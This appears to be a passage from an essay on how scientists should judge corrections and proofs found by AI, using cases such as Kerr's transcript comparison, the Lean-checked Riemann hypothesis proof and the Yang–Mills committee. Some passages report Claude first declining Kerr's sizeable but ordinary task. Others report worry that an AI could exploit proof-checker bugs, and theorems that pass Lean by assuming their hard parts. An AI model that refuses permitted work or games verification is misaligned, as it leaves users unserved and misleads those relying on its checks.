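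Cold fusion differs most clearly from the other cases in that many laboratories with no loyalty to either side tried the experiment and reported within weeks. Semmelweis's handwashing never got that kind of independent testing. Hebra's invitation to other hospitals produced few careful trials, and the one official inquiry in Vienna never began. If a dozen large maternity hospitals had each adopted handwashing for a year and published their death counts, the Paris editors would have found it much harder to blame the deaths on the natural course of epidemics.

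These remain guesses. Three of the four cases concern the Catholic Church, and they differ in so many ways that doctrine, politics or the price of books could explain the delays. The length of the delay also depends on what counts as acceptance. By different standards, the Church accepted Galileo's astronomy in 1758, 1822 or 1992. Better evidence would come from listing challenges before knowing which were right, as Shivantha and colleagues did with suspect clinical papers.

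## The case for judging a correction by checking it, whoever made it

Valla's readers could check his point about satraps without trusting him, and the first of the four views holds that corrections from AI should be judged the same way. When an AI gives a reason for thinking a published claim is false, people should examine the reason and accept the correction if the reason is sound. They should apply the same standard they would apply to a correction from a respected colleague.

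When a correction comes with evidence that others can assess, they don't need to rely on the reputation of whoever made it, so it doesn't matter that an AI has none. Hardwig's case for deferring to experts is therefore a weaker objection to judging corrections by checking them than it might seem.

### Why checking is often cheaper than finding

In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne listed 2⁶⁷ − 1 as a prime number, one that only itself and 1 divide. In 1876 Édouard Lucas showed that it was not prime, using a method that did not reveal its factors. The American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole produced them in 1903:

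2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

Cole reportedly said the search had taken him "three years of Sundays", but checking the answer takes one long multiplication. A computer can now find the same factors in well under a second, and they refute Mersenne's claim just as well as they did when Cole found them.

Many corrections in mathematics consist of a single counterexample. A theorem usually says that everything of some kind has a certain property, so a proof has to cover every case, but one exception refutes it. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which describes an AI checker that costs less than 50 cents a paper, gives an example that needs hardly any mathematics. A published proof used the rule ‖μM‖ = μ‖M‖, where the double bars measure the size of M and μ is any number. A reader can set μ = −1 and see that the rule gives −M a negative size, which is impossible. The proof works if the rule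 uses the absolute value of μ and one other small repair is made.

Over several months, Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas that interest him, and it flagged mistakes in five. He checked each flag himself, and all five were real. One was in his own 2023 paper in *Semigroup Forum*, where the proof of Theorem 17 wrongly describes which inputs certain functions send to the same output. The theorem still seems to hold once the description is corrected. Some of the other flags were counterexamples to theorems as stated.

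His argument rests on the difference, in the Lemma 3.2 example, between the minutes it takes to verify a counterexample and the weeks it takes to certify a paper. He agrees with the mathematicians who use Lean that the literature needs checking. But turning every paper into a formal proof would be slow and expensive, and he thinks it would usually give more certainty than anyone needs.

Castillo-Ramirez acknowledges that his experiment is small. All five of the AI's flags were right, but a checker whose flags were right only 55% of the time would still get five right in a row about once in 20 tries. He also doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the papers where it found nothing.

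Repeated AI checks can all miss an error. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an early draft of an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of AI checking, with models including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, found no error. A checking system called OSVerify, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than Astra, then found one that affected three places in the draft and suggested fixes. Anyone who had counted verdicts or trusted the newest model would have wrongly accepted the draft, so judging the correction properly required checking the reported error itself.

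The same rule can also help when the AI is right and the experts are wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, with answers supplied by specialists. They at first marked GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems, but when the specialists rechecked their own work, they found subtle errors in it, and Astra's answer was correct in every one of those cases. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes one of the physicists, Suvrat Raju, as saying that Astra's score rose from the late eighties to 98%, which would mean that about five of the reference answers changed.

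If the specialists' standing had settled the matter, the wrong answers would have stayed in the key. But the check took time, since a typical problem in the set could take a world expert up to a day. The specialists also seem to have rechecked their answers mainly where Astra disagreed with them, so they would probably have missed a mistake that Astra shared.

### Kerr and the second transcript

Outside mathematics there are few counterexamples that anyone can verify by arithmetic. A case from legal history shows how far the view can stretch.

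In 2021 the law professor Orin Kerr published an article in the *Harvard Law Review* about how the right not to incriminate oneself might apply when police want a suspect to unlock a phone. His main evidence was Aaron Burr's 1807 treason trial, in which lawyers argued over whether Burr's private secretary had to testify about a letter in cipher. Kerr reconstructed their arguments from a shorthand transcript by a lawyer named Robertson.

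In 2025 Kerr learned that another lawyer, Carpenter, had published his own transcript of the same trial. Kerr (2026) explains in *What Do You Do With AI-Generated Legal Scholarship?* that a quick skim suggested the two transcripts differed. If they differed on the arguments that mattered, Kerr's article might be wrong. He felt obliged to compare them and warn readers of any important differences, but each transcript ran to hundreds of pages and the job stayed on his to-do list.

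In the spring of 2026 he gave the task to Claude Opus 4.6. A second post, *What To Do With AI-Generated Legal Scholarship?* (2026), describes about 30 rounds of prompting over a few hours:

1. Kerr asked for a direct comparison of the two transcripts. Claude declined, saying that the task was too big.
2. He asked for something easier, which was to read his 2021 article, then read Carpenter, and write up how they compared. The result left a lot to be desired but persuaded him to go on.
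3. Claude then agreed to compare the transcripts directly on the points his article relied on. Kerr realised that he needed quotations and page references for everything.
4. The page references were often wrong, partly because one PDF contained two volumes back to back. Kerr spot-checked them and kept finding errors for Claude to fix.
5. He discovered that Claude could put screenshots of the matching passages side by side. At first only about a third of the pairs were right, and he had to keep sending Claude back to find the equivalent passage.
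6. Near the end he asked whether his article had summarised the arguments accurately, whether it had missed any, and whether either transcript reported a legal source or argument that the other lacked.

The result was a 22-page memo. According to Claude, the transcripts matched on every point of substance and differed only in the small ways expected when two people write down hours of speech.

Kerr could check this work because both transcripts were fixed texts he had in front of him, and because he knew from writing the article which passages mattered. The screenshots helped most because they let him compare the printed words himself, whereas a summary would have required him to trust Claude's reading of both books. He could also spot Claude's failures at a glance, because the paired screenshots didn't match.

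Even so, Kerr was unsure whether to keep the memo as a private guide, post it online or send it to a journal. He did not think he could call himself the author of something Claude had written, even if he had checked it, and he wondered whether "prompter" or "director" would be a better word. He was inclined to do the comparison himself if it would not take too long, and otherwise to post the memo with his own introduction, clearly labelled as written by AI.

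His hesitation also makes sense because a correction is usually much easier to check than a report that nothing is wrong. If Claude had reported that Carpenter contradicted Robertson on some point, Kerr could have opened both books and settled it in minutes. But Claude reported that there was no important contradiction anywhere, which is a claim about every relevant page. Although the passages in the screenshots agree, Claude could have left out others that don't. To rule that out, Kerr would have to read both transcripts, which is the job he was trying to avoid.

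### Findings that are expensive to check

The obvious objection is that some corrections also take a lot of work to check. In May 2026 ChatGPT disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős thought that if you place n points on a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. No single arrangement of points can refute a claim about growth, so a disproof has to describe an endless series of arrangements and prove how many such pairs they contain. ChatGPT's disproof relied on a deep theorem in number theory that has no short proof.

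Kevin Buzzard, who writes the blog Xena, recalls in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026) that the announcement came with statements from mathematicians who had seen the argument early and believed it. He knew many of them and trusted a few. Everyone else was then relying on those mathematicians' judgment. About a month later, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI used ChatGPT to produce a complete formal proof in Lean that assumed only the axioms of mathematics.

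Supporters of checking can fairly call this a success, because a computer took over a check that few people could have done. But it will not satisfy people who think acceptance requires understanding.

Astrophysics has no proof checker like Lean. According to Durrett, one of the "errors" that Paul Torrey rejected relied on a particular way of calibrating measurements of distant galaxies. Specialists generally avoid relying on any single calibration because they know how uncertain each one is. Torrey could see the problem quickly, but a reader from another field would have needed to learn a good deal of astronomy first. So a flag that one person can check quickly can be nearly impossible for another to check, and even quick checks take a lot of time when there are hundreds of flags.

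In one case from economics, a careless check would have been worse than none. Toda (2026), in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, tested several models on a 1985 paper by the Nobel laureate Jean Tirole, in which Toda and a co-author had found a false result. Given heavy hints, Claude Opus 4.8 produced what it called a counterexample, backed by numerical calculations, but the example violated one of the assumptions of Tirole's proposition and so didn't refute it. Toda caught the error because he knew the assumptions. Someone who checked only the arithmetic would have accepted an invalid argument, though its conclusion that the proposition is false was correct.

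A real counterexample may also matter less than it seems. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, separates three kinds in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). Some rely on a gap in the wording when the author's intention is clear, others reveal an error that is easy to fix, and a few require the author to rework a central claim. Seeing that a theorem fails for n = 2 may take minutes, while finding out whether anything depends on that case may take much longer.

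The best reply to these objections is to ask for corrections in a checkable form. An AI that reports a flaw can usually also supply the failing case, the exact line or the two passages side by side, as Kerr found once he stopped accepting summaries. On this view, people should suspend judgement when nobody can check the correction. That is reasonable when the correction concerns a lemma, but much less so when a doctor has to treat a patient today.

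### What a good record adds

Another objection is that a source's record is also evidence. If an AI has been right in its last five disagreements with physicists, it would be foolish to ignore that record when judging the sixth.

That is true, but how much the record matters depends on how good the check is. Suppose that 28% of one AI's flags are real, as in the earlier example of the 1,000 lemmas, and that 90% of another's are. A strong check accepts 99% of real errors and only 1% of false alarms. A weak check, perhaps a tired reader going by whether the argument sounds right, accepts 90% of real errors and 40% of false alarms. With these invented figures, the chance that a flagged error is real works out as follows:

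| | AI with a poor record | AI with a good record |
|---|---|---|
| **Before any check** | 28% | 90% |
| **After passing a weak check** | 47% | 95% |
| **After passing a strong check** | 97% | 99.9% |

Once a flag has passed a strong check, it is almost as likely to be right if it came from the poor AI as from the better one. Likewise, anyone can multiply Cole's two numbers without knowing whether he was a good mathematician. But a flag from the poor AI that has passed only a weak check is still more likely to be wrong than right. Supporters of this view can therefore use an AI's record to decide which flags to check first, then disregard it once a check gives a decisive answer. Where only weak checks are available, they have to rely mostly on the record, which makes the case for simply deferring to a reliable AI much stronger.

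### Getting a confirmed error into print

Castillo-Ramirez isn't sure what should happen after someone confirms a mistake in a paper, and notes that there is no public place to look up reported mistakes.

To challenge a published paper, a reader usually writes to the journal's editor or submits a short comment. The editor asks the original authors to respond and may consult referees. If there is an error but the main findings stand, the journal publishes a correction. If the findings are no longer reliable, it retracts the paper. It can publish an expression of concern while the question is open. The process can take years, as it did in the women's health cases.

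Toda's experience in economics shows how uneven the results can be. The *Journal of Economic Theory* corrected one of his own papers a year after it appeared, and a 1992 paper by Narayana Kocherlakota after 31 years. An original author signed each correction. *Econometrica* published the comment on Tirole's paper without Tirole as an author. But when Toda and a colleague criticised a 2018 paper in the *American Economic Review*, the journal rejected their comment. The paper's authors had recommended rejection, and some of the three independent referees called the issue semantic. Toda is not a neutral source, and the authors he criticised have published a reply. Still, people asked to help judge a criticism of their own work have an obvious reason to resist it.

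Few journals, if any, seem to have a rule about errors AI finds in papers they have already published. Their AI policies mostly deal with authors and reviewers. Authors generally have to disclose using AI in their writing, and an AI can't be an author, so a person has to put their name to a correction and take responsibility for it. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, writes that many journals forbid editors and reviewers to upload submissions to AI tools. *Science* bans generative AI from peer review, while PLOS and Wiley allow limited uses such as translating a reviewer's own comments. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Now is the time for AI in peer review* (2026) calls the rules inconsistent and warns that practice is moving further away from them.

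At least one leading journal already treats AI objections as claims to check. After *Econometrica* conditionally accepted the comment on Tirole, the editor ran it through an AI review tool called Refine and asked the authors to respond to the report. Toda found the report sophisticated but wrong in places. This process is close to what this view recommends, because the authors had to answer each objection without anyone having to assume it was right.

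A medical editor's account on the website of EBHC, a conference on evidence-based health care, describes a letter that the journal suspected an AI had written. The editor could not test the suspicion, because the journal bans AI tools from its editorial process and regards AI detectors as unreliable. The letter writers denied it, but the journal still decided not to publish. A surge of letters followed, some about articles the journal had never published. Such a surge gives editors a practical reason to ask where a letter came from. But a rule against AI-written letters would also exclude correct ones, and quickly checking whether each letter identifies a specific error in a specific article would remove many of the worthless ones.

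The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidance many journals follow, has long advised editors to judge anonymous complaints by how specific and detailed the evidence is. The same standard would suit complaints that began with an AI. In a digest on criticism of published papers, COPE (2025) acknowledged that its guidance has to evolve.

Castillo-Ramirez proposes a public record linked to each paper, showing which mistakes people have reported, whether someone has confirmed them and whether the authors have fixed them. The website PubPeer already lets readers post criticisms of published papers, but a reader there often has to work out alone which criticisms are right. Confirmation is therefore the valuable part of his proposal, but he doesn't say who would do it. He also suggests that journals offer an AI check at submission and have referees examine any concrete objections. Many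 of Gehrunger's colleagues have told him that they already run drafts through an AI before posting them.

A public record would help only if people consulted it, and many already overlook retractions. Jason Hu, who works on research integrity at the publisher Taylor & Francis, describes a trial of omega-3 supplements for lung disease that was retracted for falsified data. Eleven years later, more than 100 papers, reviews and other works were still citing it favourably. Publishers have tools for spreading such news, including a public database of retractions and a button called Crossmark that shows whether an article has changed. Hu says that publishers use these tools unevenly and that most AI models receive no such updates.

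## The case for accepting a result only when people understand it

A check can establish that a result is right without showing anyone why. The second of the four views is that a community should wait for an explanation before it accepts such a result. Mathematicians have argued about this since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken at the University of Illinois used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem.

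### The four-colour theorem

Four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries with a common border have different colours. Alfred Kempe published a proof of this in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years, until Percy Heawood drew a map on which Kempe's method of recolouring fails. Heawood's map can still be coloured with four colours, so it refuted Kempe's proof without disproving the theorem.

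Appel and Haken built on Kempe's plan, which was to assume that some maps need five colours and consider one with as few countries as possible. If a country on that map has only three neighbours, merging it into one of them gives a map with fewer countries, so four colours are enough for the new map. When the country is restored, its neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one for it, so the original map didn't need five colours after all.

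Kempe tried to handle countries with four or five neighbours in a similar way, and his mistake was in the case of five. Appel and Haken replaced that case with a list of well over a thousand clusters of countries. They showed, largely by hand, that a smallest five-colour map would have to contain at least one cluster on the list. They then used a computer to show that none of the clusters could occur in such a map. A ring of 14 countries surrounds each of the largest clusters, and it can be coloured in 199,291 essentially different ways. The programs ran for about 1,200 hours.

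The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was not a proof in the traditional sense. Mathematicians can survey a traditional proof, checking that each step follows. Nobody could do that with the computer's part, so anyone who accepted the theorem was relying on the machine and its program having worked, much as a physicist relies on an instrument. Tymoczko denied that mathematicians knew the theorem in the way they knew others, though he didn't doubt that it was true.

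Tymoczko imagined a Martian mathematician called Simon, who publishes brilliant proofs for years and then starts announcing results without proofs, saying only that he has verified them and that the proofs are too long to print. His colleagues trust him, and eventually "Simon says" counts as a proof on Mars. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form, although people have better grounds for trusting computers because they know how they work. A modern AI resembles Simon more closely than the computer of 1976 did, since people trust an AI largely on its record.

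Later work dealt with the worry about reliability. In the early 1980s Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen, found an error in the part that Appel and Haken had done by hand, which they repaired. In 2005 Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research finished a formal proof of the whole theorem in Coq, a system like Lean, so nobody has to trust Appel and Haken's programs any more. But Gonthier's proof still works through hundreds of clusters, and readers learn little more from it than from the original about why four colours are enough.

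### Thurston's argument

William Thurston, a leading twentieth-century geometer, thought that few people had really doubted Appel and Haken's proof. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he interpreted the controversy over it as a sign that mathematicians want to understand a proof as well as know that the theorem is true. He thought the aim of mathematics is to advance human understanding of the subject, and that proving theorems is one way to do so. He noted that people new to computers might print out the first 10,000 primes and then find they had no use for the list.

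Thurston's best evidence came from his own career. In the early 1970s he proved a series of major theorems about foliations (ways of slicing a space into layers). Within a few years most other people had left the field, and some were advising students to avoid it because Thurston was finishing it off. His theorems were correct, but he had written them up for experts in a way that did little to explain how he thought. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more of his time explaining ideas and building tools that others could use, and that field grew. This is one man's recollection, and people leave fields for other reasons too. Still, Thurston was available to answer questions about his theorems, so an AI that produces thousands of theorems might have a much larger effect.

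Thurston's argument applies to corrections. Suppose an AI gives a formal proof that a published theorem is false. The published proof must then contain a bad step, but the AI's proof need not reveal which one, and other papers may use the same step. Simpson's counterexample left Voevodsky in this position for 15 years. A community that knows only that the theorem is false cannot tell how many other results the error affects.

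He also claimed that mathematics is reliable mainly because people think critically about its ideas, and much less because they check formal steps. That claim looks weaker now, because Kempe's readers thought about his ideas for 11 years before one of them found the error in his proof, and Voevodsky's readers studied his false lemma in seminars without noticing that it was false.

### The Riemann hypothesis

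In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard formula overestimates that count by only 38,263. If Riemann was right, the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is a million when the limit is a trillion. The exact hypothesis is that the zeta function, which encodes the primes, equals zero only at certain well-understood points and at points on a single line.

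On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It consisted of 175,187 Lean files and had no accompanying paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the files held about 17 million lines of code and no comments. Alpöge and Claude had also drafted a prose version, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he decided not to publish it. He acknowledged that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

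Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, so the proof did not correct a widely held belief. But it is the clearest case so far of a major result that people could check before anyone understood it.

Checking the proof took days. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that by 21 November he had used servers at the University of Waterloo to compile every file and had confirmed that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check of whether each step is valid, had accepted all the files, and so had a second kernel that other people wrote independently.

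The same day, the Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Contributors to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, had written a definition of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge's proof existed, and experts in number theory had vetted it. By 21 November dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code. Volunteers had put Mathlib's version of the hypothesis in a separate file, and two independent tools had confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several kernels had also checked an export of the proof, a plain record of its steps that cannot run malicious code hidden in the original files. The two communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. The Mathlib Initiative and the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, endorsed the statement.

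According to Maier, some of the longest runs were still going on the morning of 22 November. Kevin Buzzard was waiting for one of them to finish before giving his own verdict. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Six kernels had accepted it by the next day.

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spate of bugs found in Lean's kernel and others during 2026, partly because AI models had become good at finding them. Some users worried that an AI might exploit a bug to get a false proof accepted. Breitner has never seen an AI try this unless someone asked it to. He nevertheless wrote a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, and volunteers ran it on Alpöge's proof. A mistake could still get past all of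 these programs, but this is very unlikely.

### What the objectors want

The Association for Human Mathematics rejected this whole way of doing mathematics in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It wrote on the day of the announcement, before most of the checks had finished, that no mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct. This is the weakest part of its case, because nobody can be fully certain of any long proof, and few human proofs have been checked as thoroughly as this one.

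The association's other arguments don't depend on there being a mistake. Readers can ask a mathematician who publishes a proof to explain or repair a step, and the mathematician's reputation suffers if the step fails. The association argued that nobody could take this kind of responsibility for 17 million lines that nobody understood. It also argued that AI companies were inviting scientists to hand their research over to machines the companies control.

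Another argument, made by the association, is that the hypothesis was valuable because of the mathematics people developed while trying to prove it. Those attempts lasted more than a century and produced large parts of modern number theory. The association holds that the new proof does not advance understanding in the same way. That judgment may be premature. Alpöge credits Claude with a new idea for extending a method known to work in a simpler setting to the whole numbers, and he expects much shorter arguments to follow. If he is right, mathematicians could still learn a great deal from the proof.

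So far the explanation lags well behind the verification. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof in ordinary mathematical language. The version of 22 November has 265 pages and reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 other statements, none of which it proves outright. Readers still have to rely on the Lean files for those.

### The Clay Mathematics Institute

The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026, the institute called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and said that the path to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. News reports have stated the institute's position more bluntly than it has, saying that formal verification alone does not satisfy its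 prize rules.

The institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* set three conditions for considering a solution. A qualifying outlet must have published it, at least two years must have passed since then, and mathematicians worldwide must generally accept it. Even if a journal published a full account tomorrow, the institute could not consider it before December 2028.

None of the three conditions mentions understanding. The institute reads it into the third, because it describes the principles behind the rules as "both correctness and the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". But mathematicians can also accept a result because a computer has checked it, as many did within a day or two of Alpöge's announcement. The institute could therefore have read its own rule as requiring understanding or as not requiring it. It acknowledges that it wrote the rule when formal proof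 was much less developed, and the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) allows only the institute to interpret or change the wording.

The institute's reading is reasonable for a prize. It is deciding whom to reward and for what, and nobody suffers if that takes two years. It has not asked anyone to doubt the theorem in the meantime.

### How a valid proof can prove the wrong thing

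The formal statement in a Lean file can differ by a single word from the claim in the press release, and Lean cannot detect the difference.

Twin primes are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Suppose that a company announces a formal proof that there are infinitely many. The statement it should have proved is:

*For every number N, there is a number p greater than N such that p is prime **and** p + 2 is prime.*

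Suppose that the file contains this instead:

*For every number N, there is a number p greater than N such that **if** p is prime, **then** p + 2 is prime.*

The second statement has a one-line proof. Let p be 2N + 4, which is greater than N. Because p is even and greater than 2, it isn't prime. In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever the "if" part is false, so this completes the proof. Lean would correctly accept it, even though it has nothing to do with twin primes.

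When someone translates a theorem into Lean, a mistake that makes the statement false does less harm than one that makes it easier to prove. Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so someone who writes "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers" has made a false claim, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept the claim as a statement, but nobody will ever get a proof of it to compile.

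A theorem is easier to prove if it assumes the hard part. The website PostQuantum examined a company's claims to have solved Millennium problems and found that four of the company's six final theorems had extra premises where the difficult mathematics should have been. A theorem of the form "given a proof of P, P is true" passes Lean's check for unproved axioms, because Lean treats the premise as part of the statement.

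More innocent gaps between a paper's claims and its code are common. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. Buzzard estimates that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the file proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with a Lean proof could easily have assumed that a computer had checked the conjecture.

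An expert can spot the problem in the two-line statement of Fermat's theorem, but other statements are far longer. A formal proof by the company Axiom classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, and its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by an AI. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's proof compiles. This makes sense because the theorem is a complete list of the groups. If one definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But compiling would not reveal a definition that is too broad, since that would make the theorem easier to prove.

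### The Yang–Mills committee

Physicists use quantum Yang–Mills theory to describe the force that holds atomic nuclei together. Their calculations agree with experiment, but for decades nobody could show that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a proof in late October 2026. Proving that the theory exists is half of another Millennium problem, and the other half is proving that its particles cannot be arbitrarily light.

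In this case, nobody had prepared the formal statement in advance. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public collection of such statements, includes a version of the Riemann hypothesis that anyone can try to prove, but it lists its Yang–Mills entry as incomplete and not a valid target. OpenAI therefore had to write its own theorem statement, and someone else had to judge whether it matched the result the company had announced.

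OpenAI took the proof to five physicists and mathematicians. David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the same force, chaired the group from the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in California. The institute's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* describes the group's task as interpreting the AI's result. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the Clay institute's official description of the problem.

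The committee kept the material to itself while it worked. Its main rule was to check important claims before distributing them, and to follow a policy it could apply to anyone, not only OpenAI. It also promised to announce any release a full day ahead. On 3 November Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, reported that they were comparing the definitions in the Lean proof with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and hoped to release the Lean files the following week. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, reported that mathematicians were already pressing for the proof. The 1,147-page version for human readers was going to take longer than the Lean files.

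On 25 November Douglas and colleagues reported that the formal theorem OpenAI had supplied for judging its claim was slightly too weak. Its formal proof was valid, but the theorem did not establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them, which showed that OpenAI had built the right theory. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, a fault that proof checkers do not check for.

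Douglas and colleagues used both findings to defend the delay. They argued that a group like theirs should hold such material for a short, fixed period, so that readers get it with an account of what it does and does not establish. But they conceded that a group should not set the rules for its own delays, and that physicists had not yet discussed what the rules should be. Until they do, the committee will release whatever it receives. It published all the remaining OpenAI material that day, marked as unassessed, with a list of the problems it knew about.

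The delay did keep outsiders from repeating a claim that the first theorem didn't support. But for about a month, it also left a handful of people to do work that many others were willing to do. The researchers whose work OpenAI had failed to credit couldn't see the omission. Dozens of people checked Alpöge's proof on its first day because he had released it openly, though they also had a ready-made statement to compare it with. The committee has not shown that it needed secrecy to find the weakness in OpenAI's theorem. It eventually published the material with a clear label, and doing so at once would probably have been better.

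The Yang–Mills case is the strongest support for requiring understanding, but it supports a narrower requirement than the association's. Somebody has to understand what a formal theorem states before anyone can safely accept it, and for Yang–Mills that took people who knew the physics. They did not have to understand why the theorem is true, and working through 1,147 pages of argument would have been a slow way to discover that one definition was too weak.

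### What waiting costs

Knowing that a result is true and understanding why are both valuable, but people can have one without the other. Kempe's readers could follow his explanation, but it was wrong. The theorem Alpöge's readers have is reliable, though so far they have only fragments of an explanation for it.

Thomas Hales learned the limits of human checking when he proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. He submitted his proof, which relied on long computer calculations, to the *Annals of Mathematics* in 1998. A team of referees worked on it for several years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all of it. Hales then organised a formal proof, which took about 20 years of human work. By comparison, Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In *What mathematicians should know about the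 Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and reliability.

Someone who refuses to accept a checked theorem also gives up everything that follows from it. Maier notes that thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's proof also covers a more general hypothesis about primes in regular sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, which is guaranteed to be right if that general hypothesis holds. In a later version by Eric Bach, running the test about 106,000 times is enough for a 100-digit number. Before November, passing every time showed only that the number was almost certainly prime. Anyone who accepts Alpöge's theorem can now say that it is prime, even without understanding his proof.

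The practical stakes in that example are small, because mathematicians have for decades had other ways to prove that a number is prime. The stakes can be much larger when the result is a correction. The mathematicians who stopped using Voevodsky and Kapranov's theorem were right to do so before anyone had found the faulty step. In medicine, waiting for an explanation can kill people. A hospital that insisted on understanding why Semmelweis's handwashing worked before adopting it would have waited more than 30 years.

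Defenders of understanding can answer that if people accept and reward verdicts without explanations, nobody will do the slow work of explaining them. Thurston's experience with foliations suggests this danger is real, and some of the leading experts on Lean share the concern. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into formal language, but they are deeply worried by calls to do it as fast as possible because they think a careless effort would probably do "lasting damage".

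Wanting people to understand a result justifies rewarding explanation, but it is a poor reason to withhold belief. If a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, mathematicians could treat it as a theorem immediately and still keep the prize money, the journal pages and most of the credit for whoever makes the proof comprehensible. The same approach works for corrections. A journal could attach a warning to a theorem as soon as a formal proof shows it to be false, provided that an expert has confirmed that the formal statement matches the published one, and leave the full correction until someone has found the bad step.

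The association's worry about dependence is harder to answer. Even people trying to understand Alpöge's proof have relied on the companies' own models. Anthropic staff working with Claude produced the much shorter version, and Rubinstein wrote his guide with help from Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini.

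## The case for deferring to AI where it is more reliable

A doctor often can't check an AI's diagnosis or wait for someone to explain it before treating a patient. People who favour deference say that she should accept the diagnosis if the AI is right more often than she is, even when she disagrees with it. Doing so would give her more correct diagnoses overall than relying on her own judgment, though it may seem like abandoning her responsibility to the patient.

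### What it costs to override a better judge

Suppose a doctor and an AI system each judge whether 100 patients have a disease. The doctor judges 60 correctly and the system judges 80 correctly. Suppose also that their mistakes are unrelated, so the doctor is as accurate on the patients the system gets right as on those it gets wrong.

| | System right | System wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right** | 48 | 12 | 60 |
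| **Doctor wrong** | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The doctor and the system disagree about 44 patients, and the system is right about 32 of them. If the doctor always accepts the system's answer, 80 patients get the right diagnosis, compared with 60 if she always follows her own judgment. If she overrides the system in half of their disagreements but can't tell which of its answers are wrong, she will typically correct 6 of its mistakes and reject 16 of its correct answers, so 70 patients get the right diagnosis.

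Overriding the system helps only if the doctor is right more often than it is about the patients she picks. If she overrides it 13 times and is right 9 times, the total correct rises to 85, which is better than either could do alone. So a doctor who is worse than the system overall can still improve on it if she can tell which cases it gets wrong.

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave a famous example of when to overrule a formula. If it predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but you know he has just broken his leg, you should ignore the formula. But in a 1989 review of the research in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who were free to depart from a statistical formula made too many exceptions, and worsened more of its predictions than they improved.

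### Preemption, from law to belief

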